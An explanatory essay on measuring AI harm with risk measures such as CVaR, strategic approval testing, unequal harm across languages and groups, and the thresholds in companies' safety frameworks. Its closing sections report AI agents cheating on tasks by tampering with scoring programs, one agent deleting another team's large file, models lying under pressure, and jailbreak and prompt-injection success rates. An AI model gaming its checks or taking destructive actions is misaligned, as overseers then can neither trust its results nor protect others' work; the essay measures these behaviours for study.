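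*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) derives this behaviour for an investor who must keep the probability of losing more than a set amount within a small limit. The investor's best strategy is to insure against moderate losses and leave the worst cases uninsured, up to exactly the permitted probability, because those cases cost the most to insure. When a large loss does occur, it is larger than it would have been without the limit. Basak and Shapiro suggest this could help explain the heavy losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, though their evidence is a model, not the firms' records. They propose limiting expected losses instead, which makes large losses smaller when they occur.

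CVaR corrects this problem only for someone who cares about large losses. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, studied traders who don't care about them because the most they can lose is their job. In many standard market models, a CVaR limit does not restrain such traders at all.

This happens because CVaR is an average, so a loss can grow without raising it if the loss becomes proportionally rarer. A 1 in 20,000 chance of losing 1,000 adds 1 to the CVaR of the worst 5%, and so does a 1 in 20 million chance of losing 1 million. In these models, the market pays more per unit of expected loss for more extreme disasters, so the trader can always raise money for other bets by accepting a rarer and larger disaster.

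Chatbot developers can't sell their worst outcomes on a market, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But a company worth $10 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so it has too little reason to prevent it. Armstrong and Brigo found that, under modest conditions, a limit does work if doubling a loss counts as more than twice as bad. Their negative result also concerns a limit set once, at the start. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) reports very different results when the limit applies dynamically.

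### When an unsafe product is worth submitting

Pass marks also affect which developers apply for approval. Suppose a trial costs $1 million, approval is worth $30 million, and an unsafe product has a 5% chance of passing (the false-approval rate). A developer who knows that its product is unsafe expects to gain 0.05 × $30 million − $1 million, or $0.5 million, so it applies. If the false-approval rate were 2.5%, it would expect to lose $0.25 million and would not apply. Tetenov (2016) shows in *An economic theory of statistical testing* that, in general, the regulator can screen out such applicants by setting the false-approval rate at the cost of the trial divided by the benefit of approval, which in this example is 1/30, or 3.3%.

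If the developer may run a fresh trial after each failure, a 5% rate eventually lets every unsafe product through. The developer needs 20 trials on average, which cost $20 million, and then collects $30 million.

The share of approved products that are unsafe depends on who applies. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) considers a drug trial that costs $10 million and passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, companies with ineffective drugs don't apply, so the false discovery rate, the share of approved drugs that don't work, is zero. If approval is worth $1 billion, they all apply, and with 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, the same test has a false discovery rate of 56%.

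Bates and colleagues also calculated what a company could expect to earn by submitting a placebo to the US drug regulator, the FDA, if trials cost $50 million in total.

| Simplified rule | Chance of approving a placebo | Approval worth $1 billion | Worth $10 billion | Worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both must succeed | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
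| One trial with a stricter test | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Two trials, either may succeed | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice. The more valuable the product, the stricter the rule has to be, which matters for AI because a model can be worth far more than its safety tests cost. If a release is worth $10 billion and the tests cost $10 million, the false-approval rate has to be below 0.1%.

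The model's main weakness is that it assumes developers know whether their products are safe. Suppose a safe product has an 80% chance of passing the $1 million trial and an unsafe one has a 2.5% chance. A developer expects to gain $23 million if its product is safe and lose $0.25 million if it isn't, so it will apply if it thinks there is at least a 1.1% chance that the product is safe. The pass mark therefore deters only developers who are almost certain their product is unsafe.

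Penalties after approval can deter developers from submitting products they know are unsafe. At the 5% false-approval rate, a penalty of more than $10 million would make such applications unprofitable if regulators caught every unsafe product they approved. If they catch only half, the penalty has to exceed $20 million.

A strict threshold can also keep good products off the market. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, count it as an error when the developer of an effective product never applies for approval, and note that low-revenue drugs are especially at risk. The same could happen to a safe chatbot for a small language community. If approval were worth only $1.2 million and a $1 million trial had an 80% chance of success, the developer would expect to lose money by applying. Hossain and colleagues also let applicants choose the size of their trial, and prove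 that a company with an ineffective product does best with the smallest one allowed, so a regulator should set a minimum size.

*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) studies risk-averse applicants, for whom both effects are stronger. They won't apply with an unsafe product that has no expected profit, but Bates and colleagues note that some with good products may not apply either.

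Many developers will want to test in batches and stop when the results look good. With an ordinary 5% test, this gives an unsafe product more than a 5% chance of passing. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, solve this with a running evidence score that averages at most 1 for an unsafe product, no matter when the applicant stops. An unsafe product's score has at most a 1/30 chance of ever reaching 30, so a regulator can grant the $30 million approval when a score reaches 30 without making an unsafe application profitable.

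The regulator can also approve a product in stages. If each stage is worth r and requires a score of a, the sum of r/a over all stages must not exceed the applicant's entry cost. With an entry cost of $1 million, the regulator could allow a limited release worth $5 million at a score of 10 and a full release worth another $25 million at a score of 50, since 5/10 + 25/50 = 1. Chugg and colleagues assume that the applicant pays only the entry cost, and nothing for further testing.

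### Several approvals and who pays for the tests

A developer may seek several approvals at once, such as one for medical advice and another for legal advice. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, find that whether the tests need a correction depends on their cost to the applicant. When all approvals are equally valuable, the false-approval rate for each test should be

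total cost of the tests / (number of approvals sought × value of each approval)

Suppose each approval is worth $20 million and a study for one approval costs $1 million.

| Approvals sought | Rate if one $1 million study covers them all | Rate if the study costs $0.5 million plus $0.5 million per approval | Rate if each approval costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |
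| 10 | 0.5% | 2.75% | 5% |

If the cost is fixed, each extra test gives the applicant a free chance to pass by luck, so the formula gives the Bonferroni correction. No correction is necessary if the cost rises in proportion to the number of tests, because the applicant then pays for every extra chance.

Real costs are usually in between. Using published costs of drug trials, Viviano and colleagues calculate that a 5% level for one test should become 3.2% for two and 2.6% for three, approaching 1.4% as the number grows. A standard familywise correction gives 2.5% for two tests and 1.7% for three, and approaches zero. In a second dataset, on social policy experiments, costs rose only slightly with the number of treatments, so the right correction was close to the standard one. Automated tests of AI models probably resemble the second case, since running another set of prompts costs little once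 the testing system exists.

The model assumes that applicants commit to their tests in advance and report all the results. It covers separate approvals, not a single release that requires passing every test.

If the government pays for the tests, the formula's answer is zero, because an unsafe developer loses nothing by applying and any chance of false approval makes applying worthwhile. A flat fee would restore the deterrent, but safe developers would pay it too. A deposit that developers lose only if their product fails puts more of the cost on unsafe products. If the false-approval rate is 5% and approval is worth $20 million, a deposit of $1.1 million is enough to make an unsafe application unprofitable. A developer whose safe product has an 80% chance of passing would lose $220,000 on average.

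## Which people are left with the remaining errors

System C's harmful outputs all go to the 1% of its users who speak a particular language, so its rate is 1 in 1,000 for them but only 1 in 100,000 overall. A speaker of that language who gets 10 outputs a day has about a 1% chance of a harmful one each day and a 97% chance over a year. For everyone else, the chance is zero. The overall rate would be the same if all users shared the risk equally.

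### A cap on harm to any large group

CVaR, the average severity of the worst outputs, gives some protection here, even if nobody knows which group to check. When a fraction q of the outputs is a whole number of outputs, the CVaR over the worst fraction q is the highest average severity possible for any group that receives at least that many. A group's average is highest when it receives exactly those worst outputs, and receiving more outputs can't raise it.

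1. Take any group that receives at least k outputs. Its average severity can't exceed the average of its own k worst outputs, because leaving out the milder ones never lowers an average.
2. The total severity of those k outputs can't exceed the total for the k worst outputs of the whole system.
3. The average of the system's k worst outputs is the CVaR, so the group's average can't exceed the CVaR.
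4. A group that received exactly the k worst outputs would have an average equal to the CVaR, so no lower cap would hold for every group.

Suppose ten outputs have severities of 9, 6, 3, 2 and six zeros. The CVaR over the worst 20% is the average of 9 and 6, or 7.5. A group that receives the outputs with severities of 9, 3 and 0 has an average severity of 4. Its two worst outputs average 6, which is still below 7.5.

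If q × N isn't a whole number, the tail includes part of one output, and the result still holds. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) gives a more general form, in which CVaR is the highest average loss under any reweighting that multiplies no subgroup's share by more than 1/q.

If all users receive the same number of outputs, the cap also limits the average harm for any group that makes up at least a fraction q of the users. Smaller groups get less protection. A group that makes up a tenth of q can have an average up to ten times the CVaR, so a limit on the worst 1% of outputs does little for speakers of a language that accounts for 0.01% of all outputs.

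### Averaging over people instead of outputs

The cap is only an upper limit on a group's average harm, so a system with a lower cap can still harm one group more. Over the worst 1% of outputs, System C has a CVaR of 0.005 and the other two systems have 0.01, so C looks best. Yet C's speakers suffer an average harm of 0.005 per output, the most its cap allows. If A's harmful outputs are equally likely to reach anyone, each of its users faces an average harm of 0.0001 per output.

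A developer can detect the difference by estimating each user's expected loss, which is the average severity per output for someone with that user's language and habits, and then calculating CVaR over users.

| CVaR, worst 1% | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over outputs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Over users' expected losses | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

C goes from best to worst. The second row is much harder to calculate because records show what users received, not what they should have expected. One day's records would reproduce the first row, since a few unlucky users of System A would look like a badly served group. With a year of records, A's figure would fall to about 0.0007 as chance differences between users averaged out, but B's would stay at 0.01 because fewer than 1% of its users would have received any harmful output.

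Tests of real models have the same limitation when they measure the tail over prompts. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) gave eleven models 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three AI judges rated each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, and the researchers combined the ratings into one harm score. These are the results for six of the models.

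| Model | Average harm score | CVaR, worst 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages hide large differences in the worst cases, but their own results support this only weakly. The eleven models rank in the same order by average and by CVaR, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. The highest average is about 14 times the lowest, while the highest CVaR is only 5 times the lowest. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested.

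GPT-4o's CVaR, its average over the worst 5% of questions, is six times its overall average, so a group that asked only questions like those would fare six times as badly as average. The test can't show whether any such group exists. Abhishek and colleagues say that SHARP neither estimates real-world harm rates nor guarantees fairness across a population.

### Guarantees for each group

*Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) applies CVaR directly to groups. It averages the losses within each group, then combines those averages using a measure that gives more weight to the worst-off groups. Suppose five equally large groups have average losses of 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1. CVaR is 8 over the worst 20% of people, 6.5 over the worst 40%, and 4 over everyone.

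Williamson and Menon connect a measure that depends only on the worst-off group to the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, and the ordinary average to the economist John Harsanyi's impartial observer. They require the risk measure to be subadditive, like coherent risk measures in finance, because otherwise a developer could lower the measured risk just by dividing people into smaller groups. When they trained classifiers on two datasets, putting more weight on the worse-off group reduced both unfairness and accuracy.

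This approach requires knowing who belongs to which group. A survey, *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), notes that limiting the tail across individuals can even out performance when group membership is unknown. This can work because limiting the tail also caps the average for any large group.

A developer can limit inequality itself. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (2023) provides bounds on differences between groups, and Zollo and colleagues use similar bounds to choose instructions for language models. One of their measures is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone bears the same loss and close to 1 if a few people bear it all. The coefficient for users' expected losses is 0.99 for System C and 0 for System A. System A's coefficient would still be 0 if the system became 100 times as harmful to everyone, so a developer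 also needs to limit the amount of harm.

Guaranteeing a low rate for each group separately takes much more data than guaranteeing it overall. Showing that a system's overall rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 outputs with no harmful ones among them. Showing it for each of 100 languages takes 30 million, and dividing the speakers of each language into five age bands raises that to 150 million. A group that receives 1,000 outputs a day would need 300 days of testing. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) warns that such testing may be infeasible when groups combine several attributes, such as sex, age and race. It proposes limiting the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of the gaps between groups instead of the largest gap. This takes less data but gives a weaker guarantee.

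A shortage of data can also leave the same people with refusals instead of harmful answers. Under Bai and Jin's release rule, a language with only about 100 calibration answers can't have a guarantee stricter than about 1% unless the system withholds every answer, which would leave that language's speakers with no service.

### Languages and dialects

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 5 to 8 in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, for a total of 35 in 375, or 9.3%. If the true rates were equal, there would be about a 0.13% chance of a gap this large. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure implies, because the model is likely to respond similarly to the five translations of each request.

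The size of the gap is also uncertain. Zero in 75 is compatible with an English rate of up to 4%, machine translation may have changed some requests, and another AI model labelled the answers with no check by native speakers. Gaikwad excluded a further 25 requests about copyright because they measured ability instead of safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics, but it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics.

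Developers fix many failures after hearing about them. But Gaikwad points out that databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so developers are less likely to hear about failures that affect other communities.

Filters meant to catch harmful content have similar gaps. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages. They measured how well each system told harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones, such as an insult and a friendly use of the same word. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters, so the gap between languages grew.

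Sabadin and colleagues found that one system missed the most harm and wrongly flagged the most harmless messages in the same language. They also found that a system can appear to treat a language well when it barely understands it. A filter that never flags anything in Arabic never wrongly blocks Arabic speakers, but it also fails to protect them.

Measurement can easily exaggerate the gap between the best- and worst-served languages. Suppose a filter has a true error rate of 10% in all eleven languages and is tested on 200 messages in each. By chance alone, the highest and lowest measured rates would differ by about 7 percentage points on average.

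Some groups are more likely to have harmless messages blocked. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were written in African American English. In another study, four moderation systems correctly judged only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. These studies tested content filters, not chatbots, but a chatbot that relies on such a filter would refuse the same people more often. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests overall, but does so twice as often for speakers of a dialect used by 5% of users, it blocks about 1.9% of those speakers' harmless requests.

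### Distress, age and heavy use

People in crisis may be especially likely to ask a chatbot for help. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for mental health support. Among users with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT's users show signs of distress. The last column applies its rates to 1 billion weekly users.

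| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, per billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warned that small changes in measurement could greatly change such low rates.

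At the time, the first two rates equaled about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported over 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new distress rates. By September, the number of users had passed 1 billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

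A limit on all users barely protects groups this small. If at most 1 user in 10,000 may receive a harmful answer in a week, a service with 1 billion users can give one to 100,000 people. If all of them were among the 1.5 million showing signs of suicidal planning, about 1 in 15 of that group would get a harmful answer, and the service would still meet its limit.

OpenAI reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65% in real use. It didn't report the remaining rate, which is needed to set a limit for this group. The clinicians who helped judge responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so even with full data the rate would depend on who judged the responses.

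Errors also fall unevenly among people in distress. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (May 2026) reported on a test of six models by the company Mpathic, whose suicide benchmark used 300 role plays designed by 50 licensed clinicians. The models generally handled explicit statements of suicide risk better than ambiguous ones. Transluce found a similar pattern in its simulated conversations. Newer models almost never endorsed suicide, but they would still help with creative writing when details suggested that it was about the user's own death. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that chatbots are good at recognising distress but often fail to direct people to help.

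The model that is safest for adults may not be the safest for children. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, scored ten models on 48,540 simulated conversations and found that the ranking changed with the user's age. Across all ages, the models avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of evaluations. The spread between models was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harm and 15.9 for being helpful.

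Heavy users face more risk even when every output has the same chance of being harmful. Someone who receives 200 outputs a day from System A is about 20 times as likely to get a harmful one that day as someone who receives 10. Heavy users may also fare worse for other reasons. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes research in which OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since people who are already lonely or unwell may use a chatbot more.

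### People who never use the system

Some victims of a chatbot's errors never use it. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells everyone who asks about a certain doctor that she has lost her licence. If 50 people ask in a month, and the chatbot produces 300 million outputs that month, the per-output rate of this error is 1 in 6 million. Each user suffers little or no harm, but the doctor may lose her patients.

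Deliberate misuse is even harder to see in per-user measures. If a scammer gets a convincing message to send to pensioners, a measure of users' own losses would count the output as a success because he got what he wanted. If the developer included the pensioners' losses in the output's severity, expected loss would count them, but CVaR over users would attribute them to the scammer and list him among the worst-served users.

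Measuring this harm properly requires counting the people affected, and developers have no list of them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that the company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to someone else. Those cases could provide a partial count, limited to threats that users reveal.

The omission can be serious on social media, because people can suffer violence incited on a platform without ever having had an account there. Sabadin and colleagues recount that an assessment commissioned by Facebook found the company had done too little before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International later reported that Meta's systems had failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans in Ethiopia.

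### How to share the risk

Someone who wants to minimise total harm should use expected loss and choose System C, because it does half as much harm as A or B. Harsanyi argued for this view by imagining a person who chooses without knowing which user they will be. That person has a 1% chance of speaking the affected language, and their expected harm per output is 0.00005 from C and 0.0001 from A.

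Real speakers know which language they speak, so they can object that C exposes them to 50 times as much harm as A would, while everyone else faces none. Minimising harm could also justify withdrawing the service from these speakers, which would reduce C's total harm to zero. That counts as an improvement unless the measure includes the value of the answers that 10,000 people would lose.

Someone who wants to protect the worst off should compare the systems by the highest expected loss of any group, and choose A or B. Rawls proposed this principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for error rates, and applying it strictly can greatly increase total harm. A System D that gave every user an expected loss of 0.0049 would be slightly better than C for the worst-off group, but it would do 49,000 units of harm a day instead of 500.

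CVaR over a larger share of users is a compromise. Over the worst-off 2% of users, C scores 0.0025 and D scores 0.0049, so C is better. The chosen share determines how much extra total harm is acceptable to help the worst off. A limit on the gap between groups would favour D, because D is equally bad for everyone.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts instead from a person's right not to be put at risk by others. He argues that exposing someone to risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. None of the four families of measure can check this alone, because the developer must compare benefits with harms for each group, including people who aren't users. C's speakers gain overall if a good answer is worth more than about 0.005, so that 200 good answers outweigh one output of severity 1. Even then, the arrangement may be unfair, because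 they bear all of the harm and receive only 1% of the answers.

Hansson's condition also depends on which benefits count. The doctor the chatbot defames gets nothing from those answers, but she might benefit from medical research that used the same model. If such indirect benefits count, the condition rules out very little. If they don't, one person who gains nothing could block a service that helps a billion others.

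## The measures AI companies use in safety frameworks and test reports

AI companies publish two main kinds of document about the safety of their models. A safety framework explains in advance how the company will decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and a system card reports one model's test results. System cards report many rates, but the current frameworks of OpenAI and xAI set no numerical limit on any of them.

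### xAI's two limits

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, used to set such limits. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, contain the same two conditions for releasing a system. The system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal test about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

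The 1-in-20 limit is a miss rate, like the share of harmful answers that a filter fails to catch. Its denominator contains only restricted queries, so it doesn't limit the number of harmful answers or their share of all outputs. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day. A model just within the limit would give about 5 restricted answers a day if 1 in 100,000 requests is restricted, and about 500 if 1 in 1,000 is.

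The limit also doesn't account for severity. xAI's restricted topics range from evading export controls on laboratory equipment to making a pathogen spread more easily. On a test with 1,000 restricted queries, a model would pass if it answered only the 40 most dangerous but fail if it answered only the 60 least dangerous.

Repeated attempts matter even more. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, an attacker has a 51% chance of getting at least one answer in 14 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. These figures would be too high if the model always answered the same few queries and always refused the rest, because repeating a refused query would never work. A 5% overall answer rate is consistent with either case.

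One argument for the 1-in-20 limit is that building a weapon requires more than one answer. In August 2025, xAI listed five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, from planning to laboratory methods, at which it restricted its models' help. An attacker who needed help with all five, and had one attempt at each with a 5% chance of success, would succeed about once in 3.2 million tries. With 60 attempts at each step, the chance of getting help with all five would rise to 79%. The protection that comes from needing several answers therefore depends on stopping people who keep trying, which the 1-in-20 limit doesn't test.

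xAI's test included harmless queries too, but the release condition didn't cover them, so a model that refused every question about biology would have passed. The condition also had no confidence level. A model that answered 4 of 100 restricted queries would pass with a measured rate of 4%, although its true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%.

The MASK limit is looser still. The test puts models under pressure to lie, so a 49% dishonesty rate doesn't mean that a model lies in half of its ordinary conversations. But xAI used the test to measure how likely a model is to deceive people in ways that could make it harder to control, and lying in nearly half of the test cases is not reassuring. The rate also counts a lie about a trivial fact the same as a lie about something dangerous.

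In both 2025 documents, xAI planned to add more thresholds. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, drops both old limits and adds no new ones. xAI now applies acceptance criteria with a "margin of security" to each risk and reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of risk, but the framework doesn't include the criteria, the size of the margin or the tiers. Two of the framework's sentences about accepting the remaining risk appear word for word in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does list its tiers.

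### Capability thresholds instead of rates

OpenAI's tiers describe what a model can do. For chemical and biological weapons, a Tier 1 model gives little advantage over a search engine or gives minor help to experts. A Tier 2 model can meaningfully help novices create a known threat. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI then judges whether its safeguards are sufficient for the model's tier.

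This approach combines parts of several measures. It resembles a tail measure because it focuses on extreme harm, including any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But a tail limit must also include a probability. The British limit for industrial accidents with 50 or more deaths sets a maximum frequency, while OpenAI's threshold uses almost the same number of deaths but sets no maximum frequency.

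The phrase "single incident" also sets the unit for counting harm. If bad medical advice contributed to one death in each of 1,000 separate conversations, no incident would come near 50 deaths, although the total would be 20 times that number.

OpenAI's assessment of capabilities is closer to an any-event standard. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task after many failures has still shown that it can do the task, so its average score matters much less. One success isn't always enough, however, because some tiers require reliable or sustained performance. OpenAI treats test performance as a lower bound because its tests can miss abilities that later appear with better tools or prompts. It has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

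OpenAI accepts some remaining risk, taking into account "the scale and probability of harm", so it does not apply an any-event standard to harm itself. Expected loss is the product of these two quantities, and OpenAI estimates both for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. But its framework sets no limit on the product, and the final decision depends partly on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. Two people could agree on both estimates and still disagree about whether the framework permits release.

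Other companies use similar thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before suitable safeguards are ready. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company releases a model that has reached a "critical capability level" only if it judges the written argument for the model's safety adequate. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, which is closer to limiting each attacker's overall chance of success than to limiting the chance per query. Anthropic has since published a third version of that policy.

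### Comparison with other models

Some standards compare a model with what is already available. METR's (2025) template to help companies meet the EU's code of practice has a section on "similarly safe or safer models". Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed the same capability threshold without equivalent protection, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk.

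That reasoning has some merit, because withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can easily use an equally dangerous one. But the baseline rises with each release. If a company may release any model that raises the chance of a successful attack by no more than 10% over existing models, ten releases could each meet this limit and together multiply the chance by 2.6.

OpenAI's Tier 2 definition for chemical and biological threats avoids this drift by comparing a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Against that baseline, the second such release would already exceed a 10% limit. But a fixed baseline might lead a company to hold back a model for giving help that anyone can now get elsewhere.

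In system cards and launch announcements, companies usually compare a new model with their own earlier one. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it reported that the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them misuse it, was low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Such comparisons show whether a company's models are improving, but a model can be safer than its predecessor and still too dangerous to release.

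A comparison of two models is most useful when one is better on every measure that matters. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. Someone who cares only about those two rates should prefer Astra, however they weigh one against the other.

Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5. Whether the model looks worse than earlier ones therefore depends partly on whether errors are counted per request or per conversation.

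An overall comparison can hide a decline for one group of users. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 generally performed about as well as earlier models, but that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm were worse. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, on its own website.

A fix in the system prompt protects only people who use a service with that prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the website's safety instructions than with no system prompt, the default for companies that build their own products on it. The same model can therefore have a low rate of harmful answers on one service and a higher rate on another, and a user may not know which model or instructions a service uses.

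### Attempts, runs and actions

On a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would fall only from 99.5% to 59%.

Third-party tests make it easier to compare companies, although their results have the same problem. Gray Swan measures the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. The figures in the last column are calculated on the assumption that attempts are independent.

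| Model | Chemical misuse, one attempt | Biological misuse, one attempt | Chemical misuse, at least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 95% |

An attack is about four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra on the first attempt, but less than twice as likely to succeed at least once in 50 attempts. The ranking of models can't change with more attempts if the attempts are independent, but it can when some models fail repeatedly on a few prompts and others fail occasionally on many, as happened when Angell and colleagues repeated each query thousands of times.

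Both GPT models would meet a limit of 1 in 20 on these tests, and Gemini 4 Neon would slightly exceed it. That doesn't show whether any of them would have met xAI's limit, because Gray Swan's tests use jailbreaks and xAI's release condition didn't specify whether its restricted queries included them. A limit of 1 in 20 is stricter when testers try harder to elicit harmful outputs.

A model's attack success rate can look very different depending on whether it is measured per attempt or over several attempts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 94.3% over 15 attempts for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. Since 94.3% of 15 is not a whole number, this is presumably the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. In Gray Swan's November contest, attackers succeeded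 against the same model in 11.4% of attempts. The two tests used different attacks, but an 11.4% chance per attempt would give an 84% chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts.

Gray Swan also tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. It calculates the share of runs with cheating in each of 25 scenarios and averages the results. In December 2026, the published rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. The table extrapolates some of these rates to several runs, again assuming that the runs are independent.

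| Model | Cheating rate per run | At least once in 20 runs | At least once in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 57% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Over 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.2 would cheat about 4 times on average and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 63 times. Both would almost certainly cheat at least once, so that measure barely distinguishes them. A company that has to review and repair each case should compare the averages. If one case could be disastrous, even GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is too high for unsupervised use.

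The average across scenarios can also fail to show where a model cheats. A model would score 4% if it cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario, or if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, the model would be useless to a company that needed it for that one task. Faisal describes the 0.8% and 62.8% as shares of scenarios, but Gray Swan's definition refers to runs, and 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be a fifth of a scenario.

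Small differences between models are uncertain too. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The measure does not weight cheating by severity. In one run, an agent trying to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. That counts as one run with cheating, the same as a run with a harmless trick to get a better score.

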